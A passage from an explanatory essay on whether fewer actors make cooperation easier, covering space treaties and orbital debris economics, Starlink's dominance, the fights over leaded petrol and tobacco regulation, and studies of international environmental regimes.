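Nobody can keep a country out of orbit the way nuclear suppliers could refuse to sell it a reactor. Any state or company that can build a satellite and pay for a launch may put one there, and the debris it leaves behind can destroy other users' satellites. Two countries had satellites in 1958, and more than 80 have had one since. This growth makes it possible to compare what users agreed on when there were few of them with what they can agree on now.

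### Two launching powers write the rules

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed in January 1958. In September 1963, soon after the two signed a ban on most nuclear tests, the Soviet foreign minister offered to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The United States replied that it had no plans to put any there. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles, which became the main basis of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, according to the web page *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* from the UN's space office (UNOOSA).

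The United States and the Soviet Union submitted draft treaties in June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope. A UN committee of 28 states discussed the drafts, but the two governments settled the last disputes in private. The General Assembly approved the text that December.

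The Outer Space Treaty binds its parties to a few main rules:

- Every state may explore and use space, but none may claim any part of it as territory.
- No state may place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space.
- No state may build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres on the Moon or other celestial bodies.
- Each state must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, and is liable for damage that its objects cause.

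Four more UN treaties followed. Secure World Foundation's *Growth of Committee membership and universalisation of the five United Nations treaties* (2025) gives the numbers of parties to the first four treaties in the table.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | What it mainly requires | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | The rules above | 116 |
| Rescue Agreement | 1968 | Help astronauts in distress and return them | 100 |
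| Liability Convention | 1972 | Pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, and for damage in space if at fault | 100 |
| Registration Convention | 1975 | Keep a register of launched objects and report them to the UN | 76 |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | Treat the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and set up a regime for mining them | 17 |

The UN committee had grown to 47 members, yet it agreed on the wording of the Moon Agreement by consensus. The agreement failed afterwards, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it, and it does not bind the states most able to mine the Moon. Developing countries wanted a share of whatever anyone mined, as they did in the talks on the deep seabed at the time, and American space enthusiasts lobbied the Senate against the agreement. France and India signed but never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia joined but left in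 January 2024.

### How many users there are now

| | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the UN space committee | 24 (1959) | 110 (2026) |
| Countries that had launched a satellite on their own rocket | 3 (January 1967) | 11 (2022) |
| Countries that had had a satellite in orbit | 6 (January 1967) | more than 80 (late 2010s) |
| Active satellites | fewer than 2,000 (start of 2019) | 15,711 (June 2026) |

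The satellite counts are from Space Daily's *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth* (2026), and the 1959 membership is from UNOOSA's *Members of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*. Operators are harder to count because many universities and small companies own only one or two satellites. The European Space Agency's annual debris report (ESA, 2026) identifies 26 constellations, or fleets of at least 20 satellites that work as one system.

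These numbers grew at very different rates. The number of countries with their own rockets rose slowly, and most newcomers to the committee have small space programmes or none. Almost all the growth in satellites came after 2019, long after the committee had stopped producing treaties.

### Why each operator does too little

Objects in orbit move so fast that a fragment 10 centimetres across can shatter a satellite. ESA estimates from its model that about 54,000 larger objects were in orbit in August 2024, including some 9,300 working satellites, along with 1.2 million objects between 1 and 10 centimetres. In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler warned that collisions could produce fragments that cause more collisions, a chain reaction now called the Kessler syndrome. ESA expects the amount of debris in low orbit, up to 2,000 kilometres in altitude, to keep growing even if all launches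 stop.

Free riding leads countries to spend too little on preventing debris, as Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, point out. Suppose a dead satellite threatens 1,000 working ones worth $10 million each, and raises the chance of losing each one by 1 in 10,000. The expected damage is

1,000 × $10 million × 1/10,000 = $1 million.

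If bringing the satellite down would have cost $150,000, the operators as a group should want its owner to do it. But the owner bears only the damage to its own fleet.

| Number of equal operators | Damage the owner bears | Does it pay $150,000 to bring the satellite down? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 2 | $500,000 | Yes |
| 6 | $167,000 | Yes |
| 7 | $143,000 | No |
| 100 | $10,000 | No |

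The Liability Convention could in principle correct this by making the owner's government pay for the rest. But a claimant would have to trace a fragment to its source and prove fault, and no state has yet paid under the convention for a collision in orbit.

Operators also launch too much. Rao and Rondina (2022), in *The Economics of Orbit Use*, give the expected profit from one satellite, when companies launch S of them, as

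V(S) = −F + πq(S)/(1 + r) + πq(S)q(g(S))/(1 + r)².

A satellite costs F and earns π in each of two periods, and r is the discount rate. Its chance of surviving a period, q, falls as orbit fills up. The number of objects left after the first period, g(S), includes fragments from collisions. If anybody may launch, companies keep launching satellites until the profit on each one, V(S), is zero. A single operator would instead choose the number of satellites, S, that maximises the profit of the whole fleet, S × V(S), because it loses money when a new satellite endangers its existing ones.

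In one illustration, no satellite can survive once orbit holds 5 units of objects. The equations then give about 3.2 units of satellites under free access and about 1.4 under a single operator. At the free-access level, fragments from the first period destroy every satellite in the second.

However, when Rao and Rondina assume that each collision produces many more fragments, even the single operator launches enough to ruin the orbit. It has no competitors to free-ride on its restraint, but it is impatient enough that the early profits outweigh the later losses. In their fuller model, the Kessler syndrome could begin any time between 2040 and 2184, which is too wide a range to plan around.

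Removing old debris is harder still to pay for, since its owner may no longer exist. *Space Logistics Analysis and Incentive Design for Commercialization of Orbital Debris Remediation* (2025) proposes charging satellite operators a fee and passing it on to the companies that remove the debris. *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management* (2022) presents a model in which countries facing severe enough damage may clean up without a treaty, though the model has another stable outcome in which nobody removes anything.

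### Debris from weapons tests

Some debris comes from governments deliberately destroying satellites rather than from careless operators. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, about 865 kilometres up, creating more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite at about 480 kilometres, creating more than 1,500. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

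The altitude of an anti-satellite test affects how long its debris stays in orbit. Thin air drags debris down from low orbits, and re-entries of debris from the Russian test peaked in 2022, according to ESA (2025). Much of the Chinese debris is still in orbit. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites had to dodge it at least 410 times in the second half of 2025, judging by company figures in Mediasat's *Китайські супутники та сміття виснажують апарати Starlink на орбіті* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

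Only the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in anti-satellite weapons tests. A ban on these tests would therefore have four key actors, not 110. Having so few has not been enough to produce a ban, because each also sees the weapons as useful against the others.

### What many states still agreed on

The main debris rules began in a small group, the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, which has 13 member space agencies and published its guidelines in 2002. Under these guidelines, operators should avoid releasing debris, prevent explosions, and clear satellites from low orbit within 25 years of the end of their missions. The UN committee endorsed its own version in 2007. In 2019 its members, by then more than 90, adopted wider guidelines on keeping space usable, which are voluntary, like the two earlier sets.

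ESA estimates how many satellites and spent rocket stages in low orbit follow the disposal guideline. The table leaves out those low enough to come down in time on their own. The ranges cover roughly the past decade, during which the rates rose.

| | Cleared within 25 years | Cleared within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 5–85% | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages | 45–90% | 30–80% |

ESA still considers compliance too low and says success rates need to approach 100 percent. It attributes part of the improvement to large constellations, which mostly fly low and replace their satellites often. So a few companies could raise the averages a great deal by changing their practice, even while many others did not change theirs. Of the satellites heavier than a tonne that have finished their missions since 2020, only 57 percent are due to come down within 25 years.

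In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, 70 to 90 percent of satellites reaching the end of their lives successfully clear the area. Many countries and companies share that orbit too, but moving a satellite a few hundred kilometres higher takes little fuel, and an operator that clears its position can put a replacement there. The number of users seems to matter less when cleaning up takes few resources and benefits the operator.

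Some regulators have gone further than the UN. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a five-year limit for the satellites it authorises, and ESA adopted the same limit for its own projects in 2023. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* reports that by January 2026, 57 percent of the missions to which ESA contributes were closely aligned with its stricter debris rules. Companies can try to avoid national rules by launching elsewhere. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm launched four tiny satellites from India after the FCC had refused permission. The FCC later fined it $900,000. Such avoidance is easier to punish when the company still needs a licence at home.

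The United States promised in April 2022 not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and more than 30 countries have since made the same promise. That December, the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have carried out such tests, only the United States has made the pledge. Most of the other countries that made it had no plans to conduct such tests.

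The Artemis Accords, which set principles for exploring the Moon and using its resources, avoid the need for consensus because the United States drafted them with a few partners and other countries accept the finished text. This is close to the method Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended, in which founders set the rules before admitting others. Eight countries signed in October 2020 (*Portugal became the 60th member of the Artemis Agreement*, 2026), and Oman became the 61st signatory in January 2026 (*Oman signed the Artemis Accords*, 2026). But the accords are not legally binding, and China and Russia have not signed. China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, so the accords leave out one of the countries most likely to dispute a landing site.

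The UN committee could not adopt a report at its June 2026 session, according to *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026). A group working on sustainability failed to agree on a work plan, and experts on tracking objects in space failed to agree on recommendations. Martinez, who works for the Secure World Foundation, thinks the committee's growth slows decisions and forces members to weaken what they finally accept.

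He also blames tensions between the major powers and a shortage of UN money, which cut the session from eight days to seven. The dispute he describes in most detail began when the United States rejected the term "developing countries", which China and several others wanted to keep. That disagreement between the United States and China could have deadlocked a committee of 24 members as easily as one of 110.

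### One company, most of the satellites

As the number of countries in space grew, one company came to operate most of the satellites. Starlink had 65.97 percent of active satellites in June 2026. That share alone adds 0.435 to the HHI, so the effective number of operators is at most 2.3, no matter how many small operators there are. By this measure, low orbit is about as concentrated as the world's nuclear arsenals.

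In the earlier example, an operator with 66 percent of the satellites would bear $660,000 of the damage from a dead satellite, and would pay to bring it down regardless of who owned it. But SpaceX has much less reason to clean up orbits it does not use. Its Starlink satellites fly at about 480 to 550 kilometres, while some of the most persistent debris is hundreds of kilometres higher.

The HHI also gives a rough idea of how much coordination SpaceX can do by itself. If two active satellites are picked at random, there is a 44 percent chance that both belong to Starlink, in which case SpaceX alone can keep them apart. There is a 45 percent chance that only one does, and an 11 or 12 percent chance that neither does. Satellites orbit at different altitudes, so these are not the shares of actual near misses, but they show how much still depends on dealings between SpaceX and other operators.

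SpaceX has made some of those dealings easier. Its satellites dodge automatically when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, so the other operator doesn't have to negotiate over who will move. The company publishes its satellites' planned paths. It also runs a free service that checks other operators' paths against them and sends warnings within a minute, according to *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

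Other operators do not always reciprocate. In 2026 Starlink satellites came close to about 650 manoeuvring satellites run by other operators, who shared orbital data for only about half of them. Over six months SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre by the other satellite. These figures come from SpaceX, which has an interest in blaming others for the risk. Still, they suggest that a dominant operator can offer a common system without being able to make its rivals use it.

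Politics adds to the difficulty. China told the UN that its space station had to dodge Starlink satellites. SpaceX complained that a Chinese satellite had passed within 200 metres of one of its own, and that Chinese and Russian agencies sometimes withhold accurate data. A free service run by an American company is unlikely to solve these problems, especially since the US military is one of its customers.

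Starlink's growth also creates much of the traffic that operators must coordinate. Its satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025 and 207,152 in the following six months, according to CDR.cz's *355 tisíc úhybných manévrů za rok*, a Czech report on SpaceX's FCC filings. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international space-safety association, notes that doubling the number of satellites roughly quadruples the number of pairs operators must watch. Hugh Lewis, a debris expert at the University of Birmingham, praises SpaceX's traffic management but thinks a collision involving an active satellite is getting closer. Each manoeuvre leaves a small risk, and the risks add up over hundreds of thousands of them.

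On balance, concentration seems to have made routine coordination easier than it would be if a hundred companies ran the same number of satellites, but a hundred companies might not have launched so many so quickly. The economics is also ambiguous. In *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use*, Guyot, Rao and Rouillon (2023) find that competition among a few operators serves the public less well than an ideal public utility would, with the operators' constellations being too large if the damage they do is high and too small if it is low.

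A dominant company may also write the rules to suit itself. Bennett School (2026), a summary of research published by the University of Cambridge, compares SpaceX with the East India companies and warns that SpaceX is using up orbits and radio frequencies that new competitors would need. The comparison leaves out how much control the US government has over the company. The Outer Space Treaty requires the US to authorise and supervise SpaceX, so a single government can set conditions for two-thirds of the world's active satellites. The FCC already requires the reports that show how often Starlink satellites have to manoeuvre to avoid collisions.

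The present concentration might not last. *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies* (Sathiaseelan, 2026) counts more than 1.7 million satellites in proposals before the FCC, about a million of them for SpaceX's planned orbital data centres. Chinese companies have filed plans for about 200,000 more with the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Companies propose many satellites that they never launch. If they launched all of these, SpaceX would still have slightly more than half, but the next-largest operators would be subject to a different government from SpaceX.

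### Was there simply less to fight over?

The early treaties may have succeeded because they required the two powers to give up little. Bombs in orbit had few advantages over missiles on the ground, which were more accurate and easier to control. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* describes the Outer Space Treaty as one of the "nonarmament" agreements, which keep weapons out of places where nobody has yet put them. Such a treaty is shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms, because it requires states to change little of what they would have done anyway.

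The treaty's omissions support this explanation. It did not ban anti-satellite weapons, which both powers were developing. It also left room for a Soviet system designed to send a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The Soviet Union continued to test this system after signing, and the United States did not call the tests a violation. Although having only two main parties should have made agreement easier, they still avoided limits on weapons they wanted.

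But the treaty did require a concession from the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1966 both were spending heavily to reach the Moon first, and each agreed not to claim it if it won. The Liability Convention also led to a payment after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union later paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for. That was a small sum for a superpower, however, and promising compensation for accidents is easier than giving up a weapon.

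The Moon Agreement is the best available test of the two explanations. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union were still the only countries to have landed anything on the Moon, so the number of states able to exploit it had not changed since 1967. But unlike the 1967 treaty, the agreement would have required them to share any profits. Their refusal suggests that the stakes mattered more than the number of launching powers. The number of states involved may still have had an indirect effect, because the committee's newer members were among those who wanted the sharing rule.

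## Blocking rules: leaded petrol and tobacco

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided being bound by the Moon Agreement by not ratifying it. A company cannot opt out of a national law, so one that dislikes a proposed rule has to get lawmakers to drop or weaken it. This should be easier for firms in an industry with few members, for the same reasons that agreeing on restraint might be.

### A few losers against many winners

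Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $400 million a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion a year, so the rule is well worth having. Suppose also that if one side does nothing, the other can decide the matter for a year by spending $20 million on a campaign.

| Who is affected | Effect of the rule on each | Fewest who gain by paying for a campaign |
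|---|---|---|
| 4 equal firms | lose $100 million | 1 |
| 100 equal firms | lose $4 million | 6 |
| 100 million people | gain $10 | just over 2 million |

With four firms, each would rather pay for the whole campaign than accept the rule, even if the campaign has only a 30 percent chance of working, because it would still save each firm an expected $30 million. With a hundred firms, at least six have to share the cost, and their combined gain is only $4 million before organising costs.

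Olson observed that no major country has an organisation that most consumers belong to and that works mainly for them. Firms that want to enter an industry rarely organise either, because they have no way to reward or punish one another.

The table exaggerates the public's weakness, because people can vote, and a campaign group or government agency can act for them without collecting $10 from anyone. It also assumes all the firms want the same thing.

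### Rules that suit the regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) went further than Olson, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit instead of having it forced on them. Economists call this "regulatory capture", though Stigler never used the phrase in the article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

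Stigler asked why an industry with political power would seek rules rather than money. His example was the quotas on American oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but new refiners would have claimed a share of any cash, so existing ones preferred quotas. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

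A rule that protects the public can also protect large firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large companies can afford drug testing more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed after the American banking reforms of 2010. So regulation can cause concentration as well as result from it.

Stigler's claim is too strong as a general rule, and a critique in ProMarket says he "overclaims". He allowed for rules that hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought they were exceptions. The makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes spent decades fighting regulation.

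### One company and 123 refiners

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from knocking, or burning unevenly in the engine. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. Standard Oil owned half and General Motors and DuPont the rest, according to the US Supreme Court's 1940 decision in *Ethyl Gasoline Corporation et al. v. United States*. DuPont made the lead compound, and Time's *A Knock for Ethyl* adds that Dow Chemical supplied the bromine for another ingredient.

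By the time of the court case, Ethyl licensed 123 refiners, which produced 88 percent of the petrol sold in the United States, and about 11,000 of the country's 12,000 wholesalers. Its licences required refiners to follow the Surgeon General's health rules when they mixed the additive. Ethyl also refused licences to many wholesalers who undercut the big oil companies, a practice the court ruled illegal. Control over one ingredient let a single supplier impose both safety rules and price discipline on thousands of businesses. A government that wanted less lead in petrol could have acted through the same supplier.

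### The 1925 hearing

In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in April 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed, as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts.

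On 20 May 1925 the US Public Health Service brought more than 100 representatives of industry and public health to Washington. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that the conference was expected to last four or five days and hear from people with rival additives. It closed after one day without hearing them. Ethyl's owners claimed that nothing else would work as well as lead, but their own researchers had studied alcohol and benzene as alternatives, and Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington.

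Six medical experts then spent about seven months on the question. In January 1926 they found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and asked for the research to continue. One of them had estimated the public's exposure from an Ethyl laboratory test that implied most of the lead stayed in the engine. Later measurements showed far more lead in city air than he had expected.

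### Paying for the science

Independent research then stalled for about 40 years. The companies had worked together on the medical question from early on. A report by their Tetraethyl Lead Committee lists three doctors, one each for Standard Oil, DuPont and General Motors' chemical subsidiary. The subsidiary's doctor, Robert Kehoe, became Ethyl's medical director while running a university laboratory funded by the lead industry. He taught that some lead in the body was natural, and that blood lead levels below 80 micrograms per decilitre did not harm adults.

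Bridbord and Hanson (2009) write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that the industry could stop scientists it funded from publishing without its approval, and that most relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. They were not neutral, since they drafted the first federal health rule on leaded petrol, but Kovarik cites several historians who agree that the industry was dominant.

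Concentration probably made this easier. A few companies could share the cost of one laboratory, and none of them had much reason to pay for studies that might discredit their product. The challenge came from someone outside their field, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had been measuring lead to date the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe dismissed his conclusions. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later studies of ice and ocean sediment supported him.

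### General Motors changes sides

General Motors and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to the Albemarle Paper company in 1962, according to Type Investigations (2000). By then, General Motors had been working for at least four years on catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three pollutants other than lead by 90 percent, and General Motors thought converters were the best way to do it. Lead ruins the platinum in converters, so General Motors, which had discovered leaded petrol, now needed petrol without lead.

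Catalytic converters would have removed lead from petrol only as drivers replaced their old cars, so in December 1973 EPA also ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages to protect public health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, had won a court order giving the agency 30 days to decide. So a small organisation acted for a public that Olson would not have expected to organise itself.

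Bridbord and Hanson recall that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job. The industry warned that the rule would endanger up to 50 refineries, but only one closed, a small, older refinery, supposedly because of the rule. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges ruled for Ethyl and DuPont in 1974, but the full court reversed the decision in 1976.

DuPont fought to keep lead in petrol a decade before it changed its position on CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, but refiners could replace lead by changing how they made petrol, which left DuPont much less to sell.

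Petrol in the United States contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. By 1986, the limit was 0.1 grams per gallon. The country used about 200,000 tons of lead in petrol in the peak year and less than 2,000 tons in 1995. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

The average blood lead level of children under six in the United States fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre fell by 98 percent between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002. The United States also reduced lead in paint and food cans over this period, so the phase-out of leaded petrol did not cause the whole decline. But blood lead also fell in many other countries when they phased out leaded petrol, so the phase-out was probably a major cause.

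In 1986 Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, according to Our World in Data. The last makers of the lead additive kept selling it to poorer countries. In 2010 Innospec, by then the main remaining producer, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq in connection with its sales. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) reports that road use ended in July 2021, when filling stations in Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol, after a 19-year campaign whose partners included the oil industry. By then, refiners had other ways to make good petrol and no longer needed to defend lead.

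### The cigarette companies' common front

By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. That December the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond together. Three weeks later they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they promised to support research and put customers' health above every other business consideration. The companies set up a joint research committee, and in 1958 they founded the Tobacco Institute to lobby and speak for them.

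One large company, Liggett & Myers, stayed out at first because it thought the industry should ignore the controversy. Its absence mattered little because the others could fund the campaign without it and Liggett did not contradict them.

In 1999 the US government sued the companies under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that they had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. She also found that they had an informal understanding not to do certain biological research in their own laboratories, which some of them secretly broke. Such an understanding would have been harder to keep among a hundred companies, because any of them might have gained customers by advertising a safer cigarette.

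Kessler could not make the companies give up past profits, because an appeals court had ruled that out. She ordered them to publish corrections. The first ones appeared in 2017, after appeals and arguments over the wording.

Effective tobacco rules took decades. The first large studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused the disease in men. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped states from requiring stronger ones. Broadcast cigarette advertising ended in January 1971. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not get general authority over cigarettes until 2009.

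The companies caused only part of this delay. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and many of them would have resented strict rules. Tobacco farmers were numerous but lived mostly in a few southern states, whose members of Congress defended them. Stigler expected this kind of geographical concentration to give even small industries political influence.

China shows that a single producer does not guarantee stricter control. Its state tobacco company makes more than 40 percent of the world's cigarettes and shares its leadership with the agency that regulates it. The government could order the company to cut output, but it depends on the company for revenue and has moved slowly against smoking.

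### Liggett breaks ranks

In 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The companies had fought such claims for decades without paying damages. Fighting them suited the large companies better than Liggett, which by then had only about 2 percent of the market and could go bankrupt after one large defeat.

In March 1996 Liggett settled with five states and with a group of smokers who had sued. A year later it settled with 22 states, acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and agreed to hand over internal documents, including some from the tobacco companies' joint legal defence. The other companies went to court to keep the joint documents secret. Liggett's owner, Bennett LeBow, had another financial reason to settle, because he had been trying to gain control of the parent company of R.J. Reynolds,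 a much larger rival, and the 1996 deal offered protection to a company that merged with Liggett.

Liggett's market share understated its importance. A company with 2 percent of sales adds only 0.0004 to an industry's HHI, but a common front that depends on secrecy needs every member, much as a strategic embargo needs every supplier.

Liggett's defection gave prosecutors new evidence and made it harder for the other companies to keep denying what one of them had admitted. It was one of several causes of what followed. Former employees of Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, had already exposed damaging information, and more states were suing. Kessler's 2006 remedies did not apply to Liggett.

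### The 1998 settlement and the companies outside it

In November 1998 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard settled with 46 states. The other four had already made separate deals. The four companies had about 49, 24, 15 and 9 percent of the market, so the industry's effective number of producers was about three. They agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and close the Tobacco Institute and their joint research body.

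The companies raised prices by 45 cents a packet on the day of the settlement to cover the payments. Smaller companies that paid nothing could have undercut them, so the settlement also included provisions for producers that had not negotiated it.

| Type of company | What it had to pay |
|---|---|
| The four original companies | Yearly payments that depend on how many cigarettes they sell |
| Companies that joined within 90 days | Nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share, or 125 percent of their 1997 share if that was higher; similar payments on sales above that |
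| Companies that stayed out | A deposit on each cigarette, held for 25 years to pay any future legal claims |

A small company that had 2 percent of the market in 1997 and joined promptly could therefore grow to 2.5 percent without paying. Liggett was one of the companies that joined. The deposit for companies that stayed out rose in 2007 to about 38 cents a packet, before adjustment for inflation.

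States had to pass and enforce the laws requiring these deposits, and the settlement gave them a strong reason to do so. If the participating companies lost more than two percentage points of the market, their payments could fall by 3 percent for each further point lost. A loss of eight points, for example, could reduce the payments by 6 × 3 = 18 percent. States that diligently enforced their deposit laws were exempt from the reduction.

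At first, this only partly limited leakage. Outsiders that sold in just a few states could reclaim most of their deposits, and by 2003 outsiders had roughly 8 percent of the market. The states then changed their laws to close the loophole.

The arrangement fits Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, because states protected the market shares of the companies they had sued. But it probably also helped public health by raising prices, which discourages smoking, especially among the young. The share of American high-school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003, though taxes and anti-smoking campaigns also contributed.

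### Do concentrated industries lobby more?

Stigler called it only a "plausible conjecture" that more concentrated industries can invest more in seeking legislation. He tested a related idea by comparing when American states began to license 11 occupations, such as barbers and dentists. He expected licensing to come earlier where more of an occupation's members lived in large cities and could organise easily. The occupation's size and urban share together explained from under 1 percent to 33 percent of the variation in dates, depending on the occupation, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". His test also measured how close together an occupation's members lived, not how few firms controlled a market.

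Another of Stigler's tests suggests that large groups can win as well. In the early 1930s, states where more farms had trucks allowed heavier ones, which he attributed to the power of agricultural interests. So did states where railways carried freight over longer distances and therefore faced less competition from road transport. Those two factors and road quality explained about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks.

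Later studies support a connection between concentration and political spending, though not a simple one. *The Determinants of Industry Political Activity* (Grier, Munger and Roberts, 1994) found that campaign contributions rose with concentration up to a point and then fell. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti) followed American companies from 1999 to 2017 and found large, lasting increases in lobbying after mergers. Following companies through mergers gives better evidence than comparing industries, but companies may also merge when they expect political battles.

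Spending records also omit much of what mattered in these two cases. A count of campaign contributions would leave out the money that went to Kehoe's laboratory. Lobbying totals for cigarette makers or AI companies don't show which rules those companies want.

A few firms can act together more easily than many, but what they do depends on what each expects to gain or lose. General Motors turned against lead when it needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, and Liggett broke with its rivals when fighting alongside them threatened to bankrupt it. In 2009 Philip Morris supported the law that gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes, and its rivals feared that tighter limits on advertising would make it harder to win over its customers.

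## What comparisons across many regimes show

Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds belonged to the same concentrated industry but took opposite sides on the same law. Individual cases can support either side of the argument about whether the number of actors predicts success. Comparisons of dozens of regimes should provide better evidence because researchers can hold other causes constant, but most of these studies have not tested the number of actors.

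### Two databases of environmental regimes

In 2002 Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published the results of the Oslo-Seattle project. They divided 14 regimes, most of them environmental, into 44 cases by component or period, and could use 37 of them to study effectiveness. Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn released the larger International Regimes Database in 2006. Their experts answered more than 200 questions about 23 regimes, producing 172 observations.

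Both projects found that regimes often help. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young 2011) reports that half of the Oslo-Seattle cases changed behaviour and 35 percent played a significant role in solving the problem. In the larger database, regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52 percent of the cases where the problem had improved.

Miles and colleagues explained success by the difficulty of the problem and the regime's capacity to deal with it. They called a problem "malign" if the parties' interests conflicted. The probability of a significant improvement in behaviour was 95 percent when a high-capacity regime faced a well-understood problem that was not malign, and 11 percent when a low-capacity regime faced a malign and poorly understood one. Capacity combined decision rules, the distribution of power and the skill of leaders, but not the number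 of actors. Breitmeier and colleagues also left out the number of actors when they ran similar models on both datasets in 2011. These results therefore don't show whether the number of actors matters.

The nearest substitute for concentration in these models is whether power lies with "pushers", the states that want a stronger regime, or with "laggards". In the Oslo-Seattle data, powerful pushers were associated with more change in behaviour (a correlation of about 0.40), but in the larger database they were associated with slightly less compliance (−0.17). Breitmeier and colleagues attributed part of this difference to the type of problem. The correlation between pushers' power and compliance was 0.53 where interests clashed most and −0.14 where they largely agreed. This explanation is fragile, because the pattern reversed when they measured difficulty by the incentive to cheat instead.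 The variable also doesn't measure concentration, since a regime in which one state holds nearly all the power scores high if that state is a pusher and low if it is a laggard.

Decision rules bear a little more directly on the question, because consensus makes every member a key actor. Regimes that voted by majority did somewhat better in most comparisons, but the difference was usually too small to rule out chance. Majority voting was rare, at 18 percent of cases in one dataset and 12 percent in the other. It seemed to help mainly when pushers were strong enough to win the vote.

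Other variables gave clearer results. A good understanding of the problem appeared in nearly every combination of conditions that led to success, and demanding, detailed rules correlated with compliance at about 0.40. The models were much worse at explaining failure. They identified many of the regimes that grew more effective over time but none of those that declined.

The 172 observations also contain less information than 172 independent ones would. Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, explains that the database splits the European regime on air pollution into six parts, and that two experts coded most parts separately, so one regime can supply up to twelve observations. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 with 172 independent observations and about 0.41 with 23. The right threshold is somewhere between the two, and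 even the result for demanding rules would narrowly miss the higher one.

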